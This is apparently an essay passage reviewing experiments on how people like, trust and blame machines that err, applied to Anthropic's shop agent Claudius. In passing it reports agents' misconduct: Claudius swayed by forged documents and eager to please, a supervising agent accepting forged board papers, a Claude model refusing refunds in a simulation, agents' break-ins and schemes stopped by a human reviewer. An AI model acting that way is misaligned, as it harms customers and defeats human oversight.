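The kind of blunder may matter too. *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction* (Jones, 1987) distinguishes blunders peripheral to the skill on display from blunders central to it. In the pratfall experiment, spilling coffee was peripheral to answering quiz questions. Claiming to wear a blazer is arguably peripheral to running a shop, but selling cubes below cost is central to it. The experiment therefore offers more support for telling the blazer story than the cube story.

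Readers may not make this distinction when they judge a machine. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, and so read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. Even a brilliant person can spill coffee, but any adult knows whether they are wearing a tie. Readers might therefore conclude from the blazer incident that Claude is bad at nearly everything, although the same model might write excellent code.

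### Liking a faulty robot

Robots offer a closer comparison than quiz contestants. In *To err is robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had 45 people in Salzburg spend about 12 minutes talking to a small humanoid robot and building things from LEGO on its instructions. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and had it make eight planned mistakes with 21 of the participants. It interrupted them, repeated one question six times, got stuck on the word "yellow" and told them to throw three blocks on the floor.

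People who met the faulty robot rated its likeability at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the flawless one. They also rated its intelligence slightly higher, at 3.33 compared with 3.23, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The result for liking is not very secure either. If the mistakes had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 4% of the time. The researchers also compared three ratings, and with three independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck is about one in seven. But they had predicted this result in advance, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

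The third rating, for how human-like the robot seemed, doesn't fit the usual account of the pratfall effect. Mirnig and colleagues expected the mistakes to make the robot seem more human, but the faulty robot scored 1.97 and the flawless one 2.33, although this difference could be due to chance. People may have liked the faulty robot because it was funny, since laughter was a typical reaction to its mistakes.

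Mirnig and colleagues did not ask whether people would trust the robot with a job, but they describe experiments that asked about reliability. In one, by Marco Ragni's team, people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. They enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but thought it less competent, reliable and intelligent. In another, by Maha Salem's team, people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy than one that behaved correctly. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, a 2026 paper, also cites evidence that users trust a robot's reliability less after it has made mistakes.

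A reader can reasonably be fond of Claudius and still not want it to run a shop, because the stories give good evidence that it was both amusing and bad at pricing. The fondness would be a problem for the public only if it made people overlook the poor performance, and in Ragni's experiment it didn't.

### Abandoning algorithms that err

People with money at stake can be unforgiving of a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a driver who takes a slower route by mistake. If the route was his own idea, he shrugs it off, but if it came from his GPS, he may stop trusting the device.

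In their first experiment, 361 people used application forms to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on the model's predictions or their own, at $1 for each prediction that was close enough.

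The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. People who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

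The pattern held in a larger experiment, in which more than 1,000 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The human guesses were off by about eight places and the model's by about four. People who saw both sets of results were still less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

These experiments suggest that, despite Anthropic's forecast, some companies would reject an AI manager that worked as well as a person for less money if they had seen it make mistakes. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments too closely, but suggest that people may resist an algorithm more when it threatens to replace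 them. If so, middle managers would be hard to convince with a story about Claudius.

Running a small shop looks easy, which might make this worse. Most readers probably believe they could sell snacks at a profit. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants even for predictions that were only roughly right. These participants were more confident in their own predictions and less likely to choose the model, although they trusted the model about as much as the others did.

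The same researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A business that buys an agent can usually rewrite its instructions and limit its spending, so a failure story that explains how to fix the fault may put off fewer customers than one that only describes it.

These participants watched an unnamed statistical model make numerical errors, with no story, jokes or explanations. Readers of Anthropic's posts have more reason to like Claudius, but they have also seen it fail much more spectacularly.

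### When one failure counts against other systems

One agent's failure may also damage the reputation of other agents. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in government services, such as deciding who receives disability benefits. After an algorithm failed, people expected another algorithm to fail too, but they were less inclined to generalize from one person's failure to another person.

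Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how people see groups they don't belong to. They asked 300 people how far they regarded various workers and algorithms as members of their own group. The workers averaged 5.34 out of 7 and the algorithms 1.86. People tend to think that members of other groups are all alike, so they treat one algorithm's failure as information about the rest. This is often a mistake in government, where different agencies and contractors build the systems, so there is little reason to expect the systems to share faults.

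Generalizing from one agent's failure to another is more sensible when both are built on Claude, because they may share faults, as Anthropic itself warned. If Claudius gives in to a forged document, a company that uses another Claude agent to pay its bills should worry. It has less reason to worry about a fraud detector from a different developer, although the experiments suggest that many people would. A funny story about a Claude agent's failure could therefore also reduce trust in Anthropic's rivals.

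A name might limit the spread. Longoni and colleagues also found evidence for their explanation when they made people more aware of the differences between algorithms. Claudius has a personality and a career of its own, so readers may see it as an individual rather than as a sample of Claude. That would protect Anthropic's main product, but readers would be mistaken when the fault lies in the model itself, as it probably does with the agent's eagerness to please. This is conjecture, because the experiments were about ordinary algorithms, not agents with personalities.

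### Who gets the blame

People can judge a company more leniently when a machine, rather than a person, is at fault. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) told 403 people about an investment company. People gave the company an average rating of 4.55 when an algorithm's error had lost customers money, and 3.63 when a financial manager had made the error. When nothing had gone wrong, relying on algorithms rather than employees made no clear difference to the rating.

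In another of their experiments, participants read about an electronics company that had advertised a charity appeal with a headline calling Covid-19 a "Chinese virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if they had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if they had read that managers did.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain the leniency with a theory of how people perceive minds, which holds that people judge whether something has agency (the capacity to intend and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People who think an algorithm has little agency hold it less responsible for the harm, and then think less badly of the company that used it. In a test with 153 people, humans scored 5.95 for agency and algorithms scored 4.47.

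A personality can reduce this leniency. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people reacted more harshly to the company when the failing algorithm had human-like features, used machine learning, interacted with customers, or did a subjective task. Claudius had a human name, ran on a machine-learning model, haggled with customers on Slack, and chose snacks, which is a partly subjective task.

These results count against the idea that a named agent shields its developer from blame. People can blame the agent more without blaming the company less. A customer who is angry with a careless bank clerk usually thinks worse of the bank too, and a reader who sees Claudius as a shopkeeper responsible for its mistakes may also think worse of Anthropic.

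But the companies in these experiments had lost people's money, offended them or sold them unsafe cars, while Claudius mostly gave people free snacks. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also mention names such as Alexa and Watson, which companies give to products that are supposed to be competent, whereas Claudius comes across as a well-meaning bungler with plenty of feelings and little judgment. In the theory's terms, it has a lot of experience and not much agency. The law often holds people with diminished mental capacity less responsible for what they do, and readers might excuse Claudius for a similar reason. They could then either excuse Anthropic too or blame it for putting such an agent in charge of a shop.

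The type of failure probably affects how much intention people see in it. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People thought it had malfunctioned when it announced the wrong result, but thought it had cheated on purpose when it changed its hand gesture. Claudius's giveaways look more like a malfunction, while a later Claude model's refusal to pay refunds in a simulated business looks more like cheating. A developer would therefore take a bigger risk by giving the later agent a charming name.

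Real cases show both patterns. Headlines credited or blamed Luna for firing an employee, although people at Andon Labs had prompted the decision and carried it out. After the false murder tip, however, the Philadelphia police directed their complaint at Anthropic. The cases differ in many ways besides the name. For example, the police wanted an explanation and a remedy, which only the company could provide.

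In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's view that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality, as Apple did with Siri and Microsoft did with its ill-fated chatbot Tay. Srinivasan advises such companies to be more vigilant about errors and to plan for the reaction. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic acted consistently with this advice when it described its models' break-ins without using a nickname.

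Her advice on supervision is less helpful to the public, because supervision that reassures customers does not always keep an agent under control. In *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), she and Sarial-Abi recommend that companies publicize that technology is supervising an algorithm, because consumers then react less negatively to a failure. Srinivasan told Brooks that it may be wiser not to publicize supervision by humans. But Seymour Cash was technology supervising an algorithm, and it accepted the forged board papers, while a human reviewer at Andon Labs stopped at least one of the agents' schemes.

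Researchers could test whether a name draws blame away from a developer by describing the same failure as the work of Claudius, of an unnamed shop agent, or of a program that Anthropic had put in charge of prices. They should have people rate the agent's blame and the company's blame separately, because if people had to divide 100 points between the two, any blame for Claudius would reduce the blame for Anthropic. They should also include a failure that hurts customers, since people who have received a free tungsten cube may not look for anyone to blame.

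### Why the results differ

The Living Library lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" among the causes of algorithm aversion, meaning that people react more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a human's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found people more forgiving of algorithms. Both can be right, because people rely on whatever they expect to perform well, but blame whoever they think could and should have acted differently. The driver in Dietvorst's example may stop using his GPS without blaming it, and people can likewise stop using an AI agent without blaming it for its mistakes.

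The experiments also put people in different positions. Dietvorst's participants chose the forecaster themselves and could lose a bonus. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's participants judged a company that had chosen the algorithm. Readers of the shop stories are in neither position. Nothing happens to them if they misjudge Claudius, so they can find it charming, much like the people building with LEGO in Salzburg.

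But higher stakes don't always make people act on their doubts. Mirnig and colleagues describe a study of a robot that guided people out of a simulated emergency. People's attitude to the robot worsened after its first error, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time. So surveys about a failure story might not reveal that some people who say they distrust an agent use it anyway.

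Being seen as competent helped the quiz contestant who spilled coffee, but it didn't help the statistical model, which Dietvorst and colleagues had described to participants as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts. One likely reason is that the model made its errors in the job it was supposed to do. A business considering Claude to handle its purchasing would be in a similar position to the people betting on that model, because it would have its own money at stake and would have read about an agent that was bad at buying and selling.
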